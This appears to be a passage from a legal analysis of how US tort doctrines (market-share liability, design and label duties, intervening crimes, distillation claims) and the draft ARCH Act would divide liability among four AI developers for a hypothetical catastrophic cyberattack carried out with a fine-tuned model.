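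Wisconsin's factors are not limited to the year of the pregnancy. A jury deciding about pills taken in 1957 can count what a company did to win approval in 1947, so Wisconsin's rule is the closest of the DES rules to one based on cumulative contribution. But a company's early role can change only its percentage of the liability. A company that won approval in 1947 and left the market in 1950 could still avoid paying by proving that it sold nothing in 1957.

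The judges considered a broader rule, proposed by the law professor Glen Robinson, to divide damages by how much unreasonable risk each company created, whether or not it could have injured the plaintiff. They accepted that all the DES makers had added to the risk, but still required that each defendant "reasonably could have contributed in some way to the actual injury".

### Lead paint and a window of seventy years

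In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin applied the state's rule to a product that had been on sale for much longer. The plaintiff, Steven Thomas, got lead poisoning as a small child in the early 1990s and blamed old paint in two houses built in 1900 and 1905. Tests of the paint pointed to white lead carbonate, a pigment that many companies had made. Interior lead paint had stayed on sale until the 1970s, and nobody knew when the harmful layers had gone onto the walls or whose pigment they contained.

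The trial judge thought this was too different from DES. A drug company had to account for the nine months of a pregnancy, but the pigment makers had to account for nearly a hundred years. He concluded that they had no real defence, and his reasoning has some merit. A company may be able to show that it sold nothing in 1957, but it could hardly show that it sold nothing between 1900 and the 1970s. Every defendant or its predecessor had made the pigment at some time in the life of the houses.

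The Supreme Court of Wisconsin nevertheless let Thomas sue on the risk-contribution theory. The makers could still escape liability by proving that their pigment could not have reached him, but this defense was of little use over such a long period. Dates then matter mainly to how much each company pays. Thomas's historians testified that the whole industry knew or should have known of the danger by the 1920s, so a jury applying the sixth factor could blame a company more for pigment it sold in 1940 than for pigment it sold in 1905. The rule does not require separate shares for separate decades.

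The pigment makers also argued that Thomas already had a remedy because he had settled with his landlords' insurers for about $324,000 in total. The court replied that the landlords and the makers had committed separate wrongs. Landlords could best control the danger once the paint was on the walls, but they were not to blame for the pigment being poisonous.

### The bill for the four firms

In the example as first described, everyone knows that C made the model that caused the $100 billion loss, so a court would not use any of these rules. The New York Court of Appeals has said explicitly that ordinary product liability applies when a plaintiff can identify the maker. The market-share formula would apply only if a legislature adopted it without requiring that the maker be unidentifiable. Using year 4's market instead of year 2's would then save A $20 billion and B $10 billion, while C and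 D would each pay $15 billion more. D would pay under either year's market, but C would pay nothing under year 2's. A court following California's reasoning would not let C pay nothing, because a maker escapes liability only if it could not have supplied the harmful product.

The rules become relevant if investigators cannot tell which model the attacker used. Even then, the victims would have to prove that every firm they sued had been negligent or had supplied a defective product. A man injured by a broken fencing sabre could not say which of two manufacturers had made it, and he lost because he had not shown that both had done something wrong. The California judges distinguished his case on that ground. D could likewise avoid paying if its model was reasonably safe.

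If the victims prove fault against all four, the nearest equivalent of the pregnancy in the DES cases is the time when the attacker obtained the model, which may be well before the attack. The year 4 market counts if the attacker bought access that year, but the year 2 market counts if the attacker downloaded open weights then and kept them. In the second case, C would escape liability for the same reason as the company that began making DES after the plaintiff was born. If nobody can establish when the attacker obtained the model, the period covers both years, much as in the lead paint case.

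The table shows what each firm owes, in billions of dollars. The New York rows are based on the assumption that the court counts sales over the whole period, and they combine the sales of years 2 and 4, the only years with figures.

| Rule and facts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, model obtained in year 2 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| California, model obtained in year 4 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
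| New York, both years' markets the same size | 60 | 15 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| New York, year 4 market four times as large | 54 | 12 | 12 | 22 |

In the last row, A's share is (70 + 4 × 50) ÷ 5, or 54 per cent. When a market grows quickly, most of the pooled sales are recent, so the pooled shares are close to the latest year's. Adding up sales over time therefore differs greatly from measuring cumulative contribution. A's method gets no weight in any row, although B and C both used it, and D pays in every row.

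Wisconsin's rule does not fix the amount each developer owes. A jury could assign A a larger share for leading the field, and C a larger share if it had removed a safeguard. The victims could also sue D alone for the whole $100 billion, leaving D to bring the other developers into the case. By contrast, victims who sued only A and C over a model obtained in year 4 would collect $65 billion in California. In New York they would collect $67.5 billion or $66 billion, depending on which of the table's two assumptions about market size is used.

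If D runs its model only on its own machines and has complete logs, it may be able to prove that nobody used the model for the attack. That proof would end the case against D in California and Wisconsin, but it would not help D in New York, because D sold a model in the relevant market.

How a court defines the market can change what each company owes more than which date it chooses. The DES courts counted only pills for preventing miscarriage, although companies sold the drug for other purposes too. A court here might similarly count only models capable of carrying out the attack. If only A's and C's models were capable of it in year 4, A would have 50 of the 65 points of market share that count, and C would have 15. A would pay about $77 billion, C about $23 billion, and B and D nothing.

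Measuring the shares of open-weight models is harder still, because people download them for free and pass copies on. The New York judges describe Washington State's rule for missing sales records. Every defendant that cannot escape liability starts with an equal share. Any that proves its true share was smaller pays only that share, and those without proof make up the difference. If B alone could prove its 10 per cent, A, C and D would pay $30 billion each.

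None of this deals with the fact that there is only one attack. California's method relies on a company's overpayments and underpayments roughly cancelling over many injuries, which can't happen with a single catastrophe. D's model did either all of the damage or none of it, so a bill for $25 billion is wrong in both cases. Justice Richardson, dissenting in the Supreme Court of California, objected that a company might have to pay although it very probably had nothing to do with the injury, and his objection is much stronger here than it was for DES. New York's justification still applies, because it depends on the risk a company created rather than on which injuries it caused, but it requires a court to stop requiring causation in the individual case.

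### Interchangeable products and reluctant courts

A company's market share approximates the chance that it caused an injury only if every unit on the market was about equally likely to cause it. Suppose two companies each have half the market, but one company's product is ten times as likely to do the harm. The chance that this company was responsible is 10 in 11, so a rule that charges it half of the damages is badly wrong. This is why courts require products to be fungible, a requirement the drug DES met unusually well.

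Some courts nevertheless refused to make an exception for DES. By 1984 federal courts in Florida, Massachusetts, South Carolina and Texas had rejected claims by plaintiffs who could not identify the manufacturer. The highest courts of Missouri and Iowa later did the same, and Iowa's judges thought any change should come from the legislature. The New York judges, who did allow recovery, called DES "a singular case". Some courts also refused to make an exception for children harmed by lead pigment.

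Wisconsin, which had gone furthest, also drew back. Its legislature has since enacted a product liability law with findings that single out the risk-contribution theory. The legislature's stated purpose was to return tort law to an earlier state.

Critics also argue that it is unjust to make a company pay for an injury it probably did not cause, and that the threat of such liability discourages useful inventions. Justice Richardson thought it odd that a plaintiff who cannot identify the wrongdoer should have more companies to collect from than one who can.

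Even so, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin gave a good reason for reading the fungibility requirement less strictly. White lead carbonate came in three chemical forms, and batches differed in particle size and in how well they covered a surface, but a toxicologist testified that these differences did not change how much lead the body absorbed. The court held that products can be fungible without being chemically identical. On this view, differences between products matter only if they affect the harm.

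Models from one lineage might pass that test. A dozen fine-tuned versions of B's model may have mostly the same or nearly the same weights, and all may have inherited the same dangerous knowledge. But fine-tuning can also remove refusals or add a dangerous skill, so closely related models do not necessarily pose equal risk. An expert could check by having each version attempt the same simulated attack many times. If all twelve succeeded at about the same rate, they would resemble the three forms of white lead. If one succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts and the others in 2 per cent, they would not be interchangeable, and the results would also be evidence about which version the attacker had used. A's and D's models have no common ancestor in the example, so they are much weaker candidates.

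B would not need a market share. All twelve versions contain its weights, so victims would know that B's work was in the model whichever version the attacker chose. The market-share rule would be needed only to divide liability among the firms that did the fine-tuning.

The best answer to the courts that refused to divide liability this way is that refusal also assigns the loss. If nobody can trace the model, the victims bear all of the damage, and the companies that might have supplied it pay nothing, including the one that did. A division would have to be very inaccurate to be less fair than that. Juries already divide blame between careless drivers without exact measurements, as the California judges noted in defending their own rule.

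Victims of an untraceable model might also have an argument that the DES daughters lacked. In a 1970 California case, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw it happen. The court made the hotel disprove causation because a lifeguard would have been a witness. The DES plaintiff failed with the same argument because her evidence had disappeared mainly through the passage of time. A developer that releases a model with no means of tracing its use is arguably responsible for the missing evidence, as the hotel was. But the hotel had broken a law that required a lifeguard, so the argument works only if a court first finds that developers have a duty to keep their models traceable.

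## Is a first developer liable for what others build by copying, reading or taking its work?

A firm owes a share of the damages only if it is liable. In a negligence case, it can be liable only if it had a duty of care towards the people harmed, however much it contributed. Judges decide whether that duty exists, and a court would have to decide this for A and B before considering what either firm added to C's model.

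The closest precedents concern companies whose drug labels, designs, books or dangerous materials ended up in other people's hands.

### A generic drug with a copied label

In September 2007 doctors gave a pregnant woman terbutaline, an asthma drug also widely prescribed to delay premature labour. Her twins had developmental problems by the age of three, and a neurologist later diagnosed both with autism. Two companies had made the pills as generic copies of the brand-name drug Brethine. The twins sued Novartis, which had made Brethine until December 2001 and then transferred the rights to another company. They alleged that Novartis should have known from published research, including a 1985 experiment on pregnant rats, that the drug could damage a developing brain, and that its label did not warn of this.

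The California Supreme Court let the case go ahead in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017), by a vote of 4–3 according to At the Lectern's *4-3 drug liability opinion might be a rehearing candidate* (2017). Much of the majority's reasoning concerned who controlled the label. Under federal law, a generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name drug, and only the brand-name company can strengthen a warning without first getting FDA approval. Novartis therefore knew "to a legal certainty" that generic labels would repeat any omission from its own. The US Supreme Court had also ruled that patients cannot sue generic manufacturers under state law for failing to give better warnings, so the twins had nobody to sue for the missing warning unless they could sue over the brand-name label.

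The judges also thought that liability would encourage companies to keep their labels up to date. Once a generic version exists, pharmacists use it to fill about 94 per cent of prescriptions for the drug, so the brand-name company loses most of its sales and much of its reason to watch for new dangers. The duty would add no burden, because the company already had to maintain the label for its own customers.

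The ruling settled only that the twins could pursue their claim. They would still need to prove that Novartis knew or should have known of the danger before it sold the drug, that a warning added then would have remained on the label in 2007, and that the doctor would not have prescribed terbutaline after reading it. The years between the sale and the injury make the second point harder to prove.

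Novartis had no sales of Brethine in 2007, so it would not have been liable under a rule based on market share at the time of the injury. The California judges allowed the claim because of what the company had done, or failed to do, when it controlled the label. Liability can therefore rest on an earlier contribution even when the company no longer sells the product.

In *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008), a California appeals court became the first to hold brand-name companies responsible for injuries from generic copies. Only a handful of courts followed it, including Alabama's highest court. Most have kept the traditional rule that a plaintiff must show the defendant made or sold the product that caused the injury. They reasonably object that the California rule makes one company pay for injuries from pills that earned money for its competitors.

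### Who controls a derived model?

No AI developer has a brand-name drug company's control over copies, because no law requires C to keep any part of B's model unchanged. C can retrain the weights, remove the refusals or add a warning, and victims can sue C if it does this badly. The California judges noted a proposed FDA rule that would let generic companies strengthen warnings on their own, and said it might justify reconsidering the brand-name company's duty. C already has that freedom, so by the court's reasoning the case for holding B responsible is weaker.

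However, the judges looked at who had control at the time of the alleged carelessness, and by 2007 Novartis no longer controlled the label either. B had complete control of its weights until it released them. It chose what text to train on, which dangerous abilities to test for and whether to release the model. Because it could not recall the weights afterwards, it had more reason to take care beforehand.

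Novartis relied on *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), in which the same court had refused to find a duty. A sailor died of a cancer caused by asbestos, and his family sued the manufacturers of valves and pumps on warships. He had worked near the equipment more than 20 years after it was installed, and by then the navy had replaced the original parts with asbestos parts from other companies. The defendants had no control over the replacement parts, and their own designs did not depend on asbestos.

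If B's weights already contained the ability to attack a power grid, B's position is closer to that of Novartis, because C's model inherited the danger from B's own work. If C added the ability by fine-tuning, B's position is closer to that of the valve manufacturers. Investigators could again use simulated attacks to tell these cases apart, this time comparing B's original model with C's version. They should also test B's model with its refusals removed, since the refusals might hide the ability.

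A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model on its own machines has much more control, because it keeps the weights, can inspect what customers do with the altered model and can withdraw it. Such a company might reasonably owe a continuing duty, much like a drug maker's duty to keep its labels current.

A developer may also be liable for what it says about its model. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, a person who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to people whom the error foreseeably endangers. The California Supreme Court applied this rule to a school district that wrote a misleading letter recommending a former employee. He molested a student at his next school, and the court held that the district could be liable to her although she had never seen the letter. Suppose that B released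 its weights with a report that said, without adequate testing, that the model could not help with attacks on infrastructure. If C relied on the report and skipped its own tests, victims of an attack that C's model assisted could argue that B was liable for the false assurance, without having to show that the release itself was careless.

### Designs that other companies manufactured

Two Texas cases come closer to the way AI developers share their work, because the designer wanted other companies to use the design.

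In the 1960s the aluminium company Alcoa designed a system for putting aluminium caps on soft drink bottles. It sold a capping machine to a bottler in Houston, and another company made the caps under licence. In 1976 a cap blew off a bottle of 7-Up and badly injured James Alm's eye. A jury found Alcoa 55 per cent negligent and the bottler 45 per cent, and set Alm's actual damages at $300,500. An intermediate court reversed the judgment. In *Alm v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1986), the Texas Supreme Court held that a designer who does not manufacture the product must still use ordinary care in designing it, and must warn of its hazards if a reasonably prudent designer would do so.

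Alcoa argued that warning the bottler was enough. The court accepted that a company can sometimes rely on an intermediary, as when a drug company warns doctors instead of patients, but only if it has reasonable assurance that the warning will reach the people in danger. B would find that test hard to meet, because it could warn C about a hazard but could not expect C to warn power station operators, or expect the warning to protect them if C did.

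Ten years later the same court, the Texas Supreme Court, reached a different result in *Firestone Steel Products Co. v. Barajas* (1996). Firestone had designed a wheel for tubeless tyres in the late 1950s and let the whole industry use the design for free, expecting this to increase demand for its own products. Another manufacturer, Kelsey-Hayes, adapted the design to make a narrower wheel for small trucks. Jimmy Barajas apparently tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on one of these 16.5-inch wheels, and the tyre exploded and killed him. The majority held that Firestone owed him no duty because it had not designed, made or sold that wheel.

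The majority said that a "concept" is not a product. If it were, they reasoned, the first car company to develop air bags could be liable for other companies' air bags, and a successor to the Wright brothers' business could be liable for other companies' aeroplanes. They distinguished Firestone from Alcoa, which had designed the cap, made the capping machine and marketed the process. Firestone had taken no part in making or marketing the Kelsey-Hayes wheel and had received no royalty from it.

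Justice Enoch agreed that Firestone was not strictly liable but would have let the negligence claim continue. The Barajas family had alleged that the feature Firestone designed allowed the mismatch between tyre and wheel. Enoch thought that Firestone's duty came from designing that feature, and that Kelsey-Hayes's changes affected only whether the family could prove carelessness and causation. He also thought it strange for a designer to have less responsibility the more widely an industry adopts its design, and saw a free licence intended to win wide adoption as a reason to impose a duty.

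His argument is good for features that are unsafe in themselves, but A's training method is different. The family claimed that Firestone's design was defective, whereas A's method works as A described it and the danger comes from how capable the resulting models are. It is hard to see how A could have designed the method more carefully, unless being careful meant keeping it secret. A has an even simpler defence under the majority's rule, because its method, like the air bag, is a concept that others copied and modified. A would therefore almost certainly owe no duty to the victims in Texas.

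B is closer to a company that supplies a part to another manufacturer than to Firestone. Firestone won largely because it proved that it had not designed even a component of the wheel. B cannot prove the equivalent, because it gave C the weights, which C altered and then released as part of its own model. B does resemble Firestone in that it gave its work away and took no part in C's business.

Even so, B could argue that C had changed the part. In Texas a seller is strictly liable only if its product reaches the user without substantial change. C might have removed every refusal by altering less than 1 per cent of the weights in B's model. A court concerned with safety should ask how much more dangerous the model became, since the proportion of weights altered is a poor measure of that. Courts also hesitate to impose strict product liability on companies that make sound components for someone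 else's defective product, partly because the component maker cannot insure against every possible use. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern may be stronger for general-purpose models, which have far more possible uses than a component such as a valve.

Product liability might not cover B's release. The Texas Legislature's *Products Liability* statute counts designers as manufacturers only if they also place the product or a component in the stream of commerce. Ramakrishnan argues that an open-weight release could count as commercial distribution if the company did it for business advantage, such as increasing demand for something else it sells. A release without a commercial motive almost certainly would not. He also warns against stretching product liability to cover such releases, because it applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, and a hobbyist who put a free model into a small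 application could then be liable for its defects.

Negligence covers both kinds of release, so B's motive would matter less than its care. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that supplies its model to a university. The university carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university may be liable but the original developer should not be, unless it had reason to expect carelessness. B never had a chance to judge whether C would be careful, because it gave the weights to anyone who wanted them. It would have to defend its decision to release the model to everyone, including the least careful and most malicious people.

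### Publishing a method

A published its method in a paper, so a claim against A would also raise a question under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people used an encyclopedia of mushrooms to gather wild mushrooms, ate them, and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had not written or edited the book. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, holding that strict product liability does not cover the ideas in a book and that a publisher has no general duty to check whether its books are accurate. The judges worried that authors and publishers would otherwise be afraid to share ideas.

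The decision does not fully protect people who write a technical paper, because they know far more about its contents than a publisher does. But claims over dangerous information usually depend on the information being false. The mushroom collectors complained of false information, and section 311 also requires it. A's paper was correct, so anyone who sued A would be asking a court to hold a company liable for publishing true information that readers then misused.

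In at least one extreme case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a US federal appeals court allowed victims' relatives to sue a publisher for aiding and abetting murder. A contract killer had murdered three people after following many of the instructions in the publisher's manual for hired killers. To get an early ruling on free speech, the publisher conceded that it had intended the book to help criminals and had helped this one. The court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, distinguishing detailed instruction, given with the intention of helping with crimes, from abstract advocacy of crime. It also suggested that free-speech law might require proof of that intention, so that a publisher would not be liable merely because it could foresee that some reader would misuse a book.

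A paper on training models to reason is very unlikely to meet that standard. Developer A presumably wanted credit, recruits or influence, and knew that a few readers might be dangerous. Someone who published instructions for removing a model's refusals along with advice on attacking power stations, and who wanted readers to follow both, could meet it. An author who carelessly revealed a dangerous technique without wanting anyone to use it would probably escape liability, even if a prudent researcher would have left out the details.

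A court might reach the same result without mentioning the Constitution. California judges refuse to find a duty of care where an activity's usefulness to society and the burden of avoiding the harm outweigh the benefits of liability. Publishing general research is a strong candidate for that exception. Applying it would also spare courts from tracing every model back to the inventors of the transformer.

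B could claim that publishing weights is speech too, but its argument is weaker. The judges in the mushroom case distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might be like the charts. Weights resemble charts because people use them as tools. Few people could learn anything by reading billions of numbers, but anyone with suitable computers can run them. Courts have treated computer code as speech while still allowing restrictions on what it does when someone runs it, as a federal appeals court did in a 2001 case about software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. According to Ramakrishnan, the trial judge in *Garcia* held that a chatbot was a product, but the law on software in general remains unsettled.

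### Guarding dangerous things against theft

A developer may also lose control of its work against its will. Robert Stevens died after inhaling anthrax sent to his workplace in the autumn of 2001. His widow sued the US government and Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, alleging that they had carelessly stored, secured or transported the anthrax. According to WFSU's *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008), the defendants replied that they were not responsible for a third party's wrongdoing because they had no special relationship with Stevens.

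According to the Florida Supreme Court, his widow relied on a broader duty than one to control the criminal: a duty to take care whenever an activity creates a foreseeable risk to other people. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, asked the Florida judges whether a laboratory that handles "ultra-hazardous materials" owes the public reasonable care to prevent their unauthorised interception and release. In October 2008 they answered that it does. This established only a duty, so the widow still had to prove carelessness. Battelle had also argued, according to the Eleventh Circuit, that she could not prove proximate cause.

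Ramakrishnan applies the anthrax case to stolen weights. He imagines a developer that protects a dangerous model poorly, and an employee who steals it and uses it to kill many people. Negligence applies, but product liability does not, since nobody sold or distributed the model. Courts sometimes make exceptions to the general duty of care for crimes by third parties, but he finds that they often refuse to when a thief takes something dangerous from the defendant and the harm is both highly foreseeable and especially severe. He reaches the same conclusion about a developer that carelessly sends its weights to a government laboratory and loses them on the way, or that gives them to an outside tester without discovering that a malicious insider works there.

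Some developers already guard their weights against theft. Ramakrishnan cites a report that OpenAI staff took the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards. Such precautions show that a company foresaw theft, which would make it hard to argue later that nobody could have expected it.

Suppose that, unlike in the example, B had kept its model closed and C had obtained the weights by bribing one of B's engineers. If B's security was careless, the anthrax case would give the victims a good argument that B owed them a duty. It would be odd if B had a duty when it failed to stop a theft but not when it offered the same weights to everybody.

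Open release may still differ in principle from a badly locked laboratory, which benefits nobody, because it can benefit researchers, small companies and the public. A court could count those benefits when deciding whether B had acted reasonably. Ramakrishnan takes this view, arguing that the ordinary duty of care covers open release unless judges create an exception for policy reasons. The benefits would help B less if it had never tested the model for dangerous abilities.

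### When a criminal acts last

The attacker in year 4 chose to cause the loss, and both A and B would argue that this choice broke the connection between their work and the harm. Lawyers call a later act by someone else an intervening cause. Courts once treated a deliberate crime as a very strong reason to excuse everyone earlier in the chain, but the modern rule has more exceptions.

Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of such a crime is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a laboratory has to lock up anthrax because somebody might steal it and kill people with it, so a laboratory that fails to do so is not excused if that happens. Likewise, if releasing the weights was careless because criminals were likely to use them for cyberattacks, a cyberattack would not excuse B.

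The rule helps the victims only after they have shown that the release was careless. Almost any useful product helps some criminals, and courts often protect ordinary businesses from liability for this. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware more widely. He thinks it implausible to hold either developer liable just for releasing its model, but he rejects the view that the original developer should never be liable for misuse.

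The difference may depend on how specific the danger was. A general ability to write software is useful to millions of people, and a developer can hardly remove it without ruining the model. An ability to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network without human help is much closer to anthrax. If B's tests had found an ability like that, or if B had avoided testing because it suspected what the tests would show, a court would have good grounds to hold B responsible.

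The example involves two intervening acts, C's alteration of B's model and the attacker's use of it. B could foresee both. Removing refusals from open weights is common and cheap, so a careful developer would assume someone would do it. C's conduct would affect how a court divided blame between C and B, but would not necessarily excuse B.

A's position is better at each step. B's decisions to use the method and release the weights, C's fine-tuning and the attacker's crime all came between A's paper and the harm. Judges do not count the steps, but a plaintiff has to identify the hazard that made A's conduct careless. The prospect that other companies will train better models is too general a hazard, because almost all published research in the field is meant to help them do so.

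The victims must still show that B's carelessness caused the loss. If B should have tested for another month, for example, they must show that the extra tests would have stopped the release or led to better safeguards. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court accepted that a jury may infer that negligence caused an accident if the conduct was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. In an older case, a ship's captain did not go back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had been missing for more than five hours. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the shipowner had to pay in full.

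That leniency could help victims prove that B was a cause, but it would not establish the size of B's share. A court could infer that B's release probably made the attack possible whether B supplied most of the dangerous ability or only a small part of it.

### Are harvested answers stolen?

C trained its model partly on answers from A's model, in breach of A's terms of use. A would probably say it was a victim too. Whether that helps A depends partly on what rights it had in the answers and partly on whether it had a duty to guard them.

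Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillation is not theft of a model, because the student's developer never enters the teacher's internal systems and sees only the teacher's answers. Tiwari, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, agrees that existing law covers distillation poorly. Their analyses suggest the following prospects for a suit by A against C.

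| Claim by A | Main weakness | When it could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | American law protects only work with a human author, which most of the model's answers lack | If C also copied text or software that A's staff had written |
| Patent | Training on answers does not by itself use a patented method | If C carried out A's patented process in some other way |
| Trade secret | Any customer can obtain the answers, so they are not secret | If C extracted hidden information, or perhaps if it used improper means to collect answers on a huge scale |
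| Breach of contract | The terms bind only the customer who accepted them, so C could buy the answers from a broker | If C opened the accounts itself |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking | A paying customer has permission to use the system | If A shut C out and C returned through false accounts or other people's passwords |

Tiwari and Sokhansanj disagree about how far trade secret law reaches. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, the defendants paid a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website and used them to build a rival service. Any visitor could get a quote, but a federal appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret, and later affirmed that collecting the quotes with a bot was improper. Tiwari thinks courts might extend this reasoning to mass distillation, though she concedes that a paying customer has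 express permission to ask questions. Sokhansanj regards the case as the outer limit of trade secret law, because it involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. He seems right about the law as it stands, since a million answers from a model are not a copy of anything that A had stored and kept secret.

Tiwari wants a narrow federal law against large-scale extraction intended to replicate a competitor's model, because the two bills she describes target foreign companies and would not cover an American C. Sokhansanj would focus legislation on fraudulent accounts and opposes any new property right in model outputs, noting that frontier developers trained their own models on other people's writing. Klaassen's *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (2026) finds the same inconsistency in the US government's position. In September 2026 the Justice Department told a court that training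 on copyrighted text is fair use, yet the government treats Chinese laboratories' training on American models' answers as malicious.

A contract claim against C would compensate A for its own losses, but it would not settle whether A owed anything to the people C's model harmed. C's breach of A's terms does not automatically excuse A from a duty to others, just as the theft of the anthrax did not excuse the laboratories.

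However, unlike anthrax, most answers sold one at a time to paying customers are harmless by themselves, and only a developer with its own model, computers and training programme can turn them into something dangerous. A also had a legitimate reason to send them out. If C had followed the rules and bought a few thousand answers, A would look like an ordinary seller whose customer later did something wrong.

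The argument against A would be stronger if A had noticed C's false accounts, understood that C was collecting answers about cyberattacks, and left the accounts open because they were profitable. A could not easily claim that harvesting on this scale was unforeseeable, because several American developers have complained publicly about it. If A insisted that its answers were valuable and dangerous enough to count as stolen, it would also give the victims reason to ask how well it had guarded those answers.

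Even then, the victims would have to show that closing the accounts would have prevented the loss, which would probably be difficult. Sokhansanj thinks nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities, and suggests that CAISI study whether it materially improves them and whether existing open-weight models would give the same help. If C could have obtained equally good training data from an open model, A's carelessness made no difference, but if A's answers supplied the one skill that B's weights lacked, the victims would have a much better case.

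So A could be liable, if at all, mainly for failing to stop C from harvesting its answers. Its published method, which mattered most to the whole field, would probably not add to its liability. If a judge dismissed the claim against A, the loss would still be $100 billion. C could pay only $5 billion, so under joint and several liability the victims could claim the other $95 billion from B. B could not recover any of it from A through a contribution claim, because a firm that owes the victims nothing has no share to pay.

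## What do AI bills and statutes say about models derived from other models?

A legislature could change that result by passing a statute that names the developers who must pay for harm done by a later model. The most direct attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill, a finished text that any US state can adopt but that has no legal force until one does.

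### The chain of development

The ARCH Act would make the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives, so developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect because, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the evidence is inside the companies' laboratories, where victims cannot see it.

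Liability would fall on every frontier AI developer in the model's "chain of development". A developer belongs to the chain if its work in designing, training, modifying or releasing the model, or a predecessor, contributed to the capability that did the harm or to the way someone deployed the model. The definition expressly includes:

- the developer of any base model from which the harmful model was derived through fine-tuning, distillation or another change after training;
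- any developer that carried out material fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other capability enhancement;
- any developer that released weights or "other technical artifacts" that enabled the harmful deployment.

Liability is joint and several. In contribution claims between the developers, a court would divide the loss by "proportionate causal contribution". It would consider how far each developer's contribution to the model's capabilities was a proximate cause of the harm, how much each contributed to the configuration in which the model was running, and how close each developer's actions were to the harm in time and function.

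The institute has in effect chosen to divide liability by contribution rather than market share, with a discount for older contributions. D would pay nothing, and it would not matter whether a court looked at the market in year 2 or year 4. If B's weights from year 2 and another firm's improvement from year 3 had added equally to the danger, the later firm would probably owe more.

The bill does not rank these considerations or give a method for measuring them. Courts normally use proximate cause as a yes-or-no limit on liability, so a judge would also have to decide what a degree of it means. More surprisingly, the bill leaves out fault. Suppose B had tested its model thoroughly and C had deliberately stripped out the refusals. C's choice would raise its share only through its effect on the deployed model, and B's testing would not lower B's share. Strict liability towards victims doesn't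 require leaving out fault, since a statute could let victims recover without proving it and still let the developers argue about it among themselves.

### Applying the ARCH Act to the four firms

A seems to belong to the chain. C's model was derived partly from A's through distillation, and the bill makes no exception for a rival that takes outputs without permission. In an ordinary negligence case, A could argue that it owed the victims no duty or that it had worked hard to shut down false accounts, but neither argument would help against strict liability. A could better argue that the chain covers only developers whose own "acts or omissions" contributed, and that the harvesting was C's act, though A did train the model whose answers C used. The bill also excludes contributions so remote that "no reasonable factfinder" could call them a proximate cause. That is roughly the test for keeping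 a dispute from a jury, and A would have trouble meeting it before trial.

The Act might not cover C at all. A "frontier AI developer" must have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and must also develop, maintain or control a frontier model. C built the harmful model only by fine-tuning B's weights. If C never conducted or directed a run of that size, it would have no obligations under the Act, though victims could still sue it under other law.

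B might not be covered either. If B trained its model with as much computing as DeepSeek-V3.2, roughly a twenty-fourth of the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, and had never made a larger training run, it would not be a frontier AI developer, and the clause on open-weight releases would not apply to it.

| Firms that have made a run above the threshold | Firms liable under the Act | Who bears the $100 billion if C can pay only $5 billion |
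|---|---|---|
| A | A | A, with nobody to pursue under the Act |
| A and B | A and B | A and B |
| A, B and C | A, B and C | C pays up to $5 billion, and A and B divide the rest |

In the first row, the only firm the Act still covers is the one whose outputs another firm took against its wishes. The threshold works badly here because the more computing a firm saves by building on other people's work, the more likely it is to fall outside the Act. The bill puts the figure in square brackets, so a state could choose a lower one, but any number low enough to cover C would also cover a great many harmless fine-tuners.

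The institute's summary describes the Act as covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill itself applies that threshold to the developer's history and defines a frontier model only by what it can do. A is liable under the bill's wording, but under the summary's version C's model might not count as a frontier model, in which case A would not be liable either.

It is unclear whether A's paper is a "technical artifact". Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it, so a "technical artifact" listed after model weights is more likely to mean code or training data than a paper. The clause also covers artifacts that enable a model's deployment, whereas a paper helps someone train one. A could not safely rely on these arguments, though, because a paper published with working code and detailed settings is more likely to count. If a court did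 count the paper, A would be in the chain even if C had never used A's outputs.

The inventors of the transformer would have to rely on the bill's exclusion for remote contributions to avoid liability. The bill exempts universities, but only accredited institutions as defined by federal education law, which means those in the United States. A Chinese or British university would need another defence. The bill also exempts companies that supply datasets, provided they did not direct or materially shape the model's development. If C had bought A's answers from a broker, the broker could be exempt while A remained liable.

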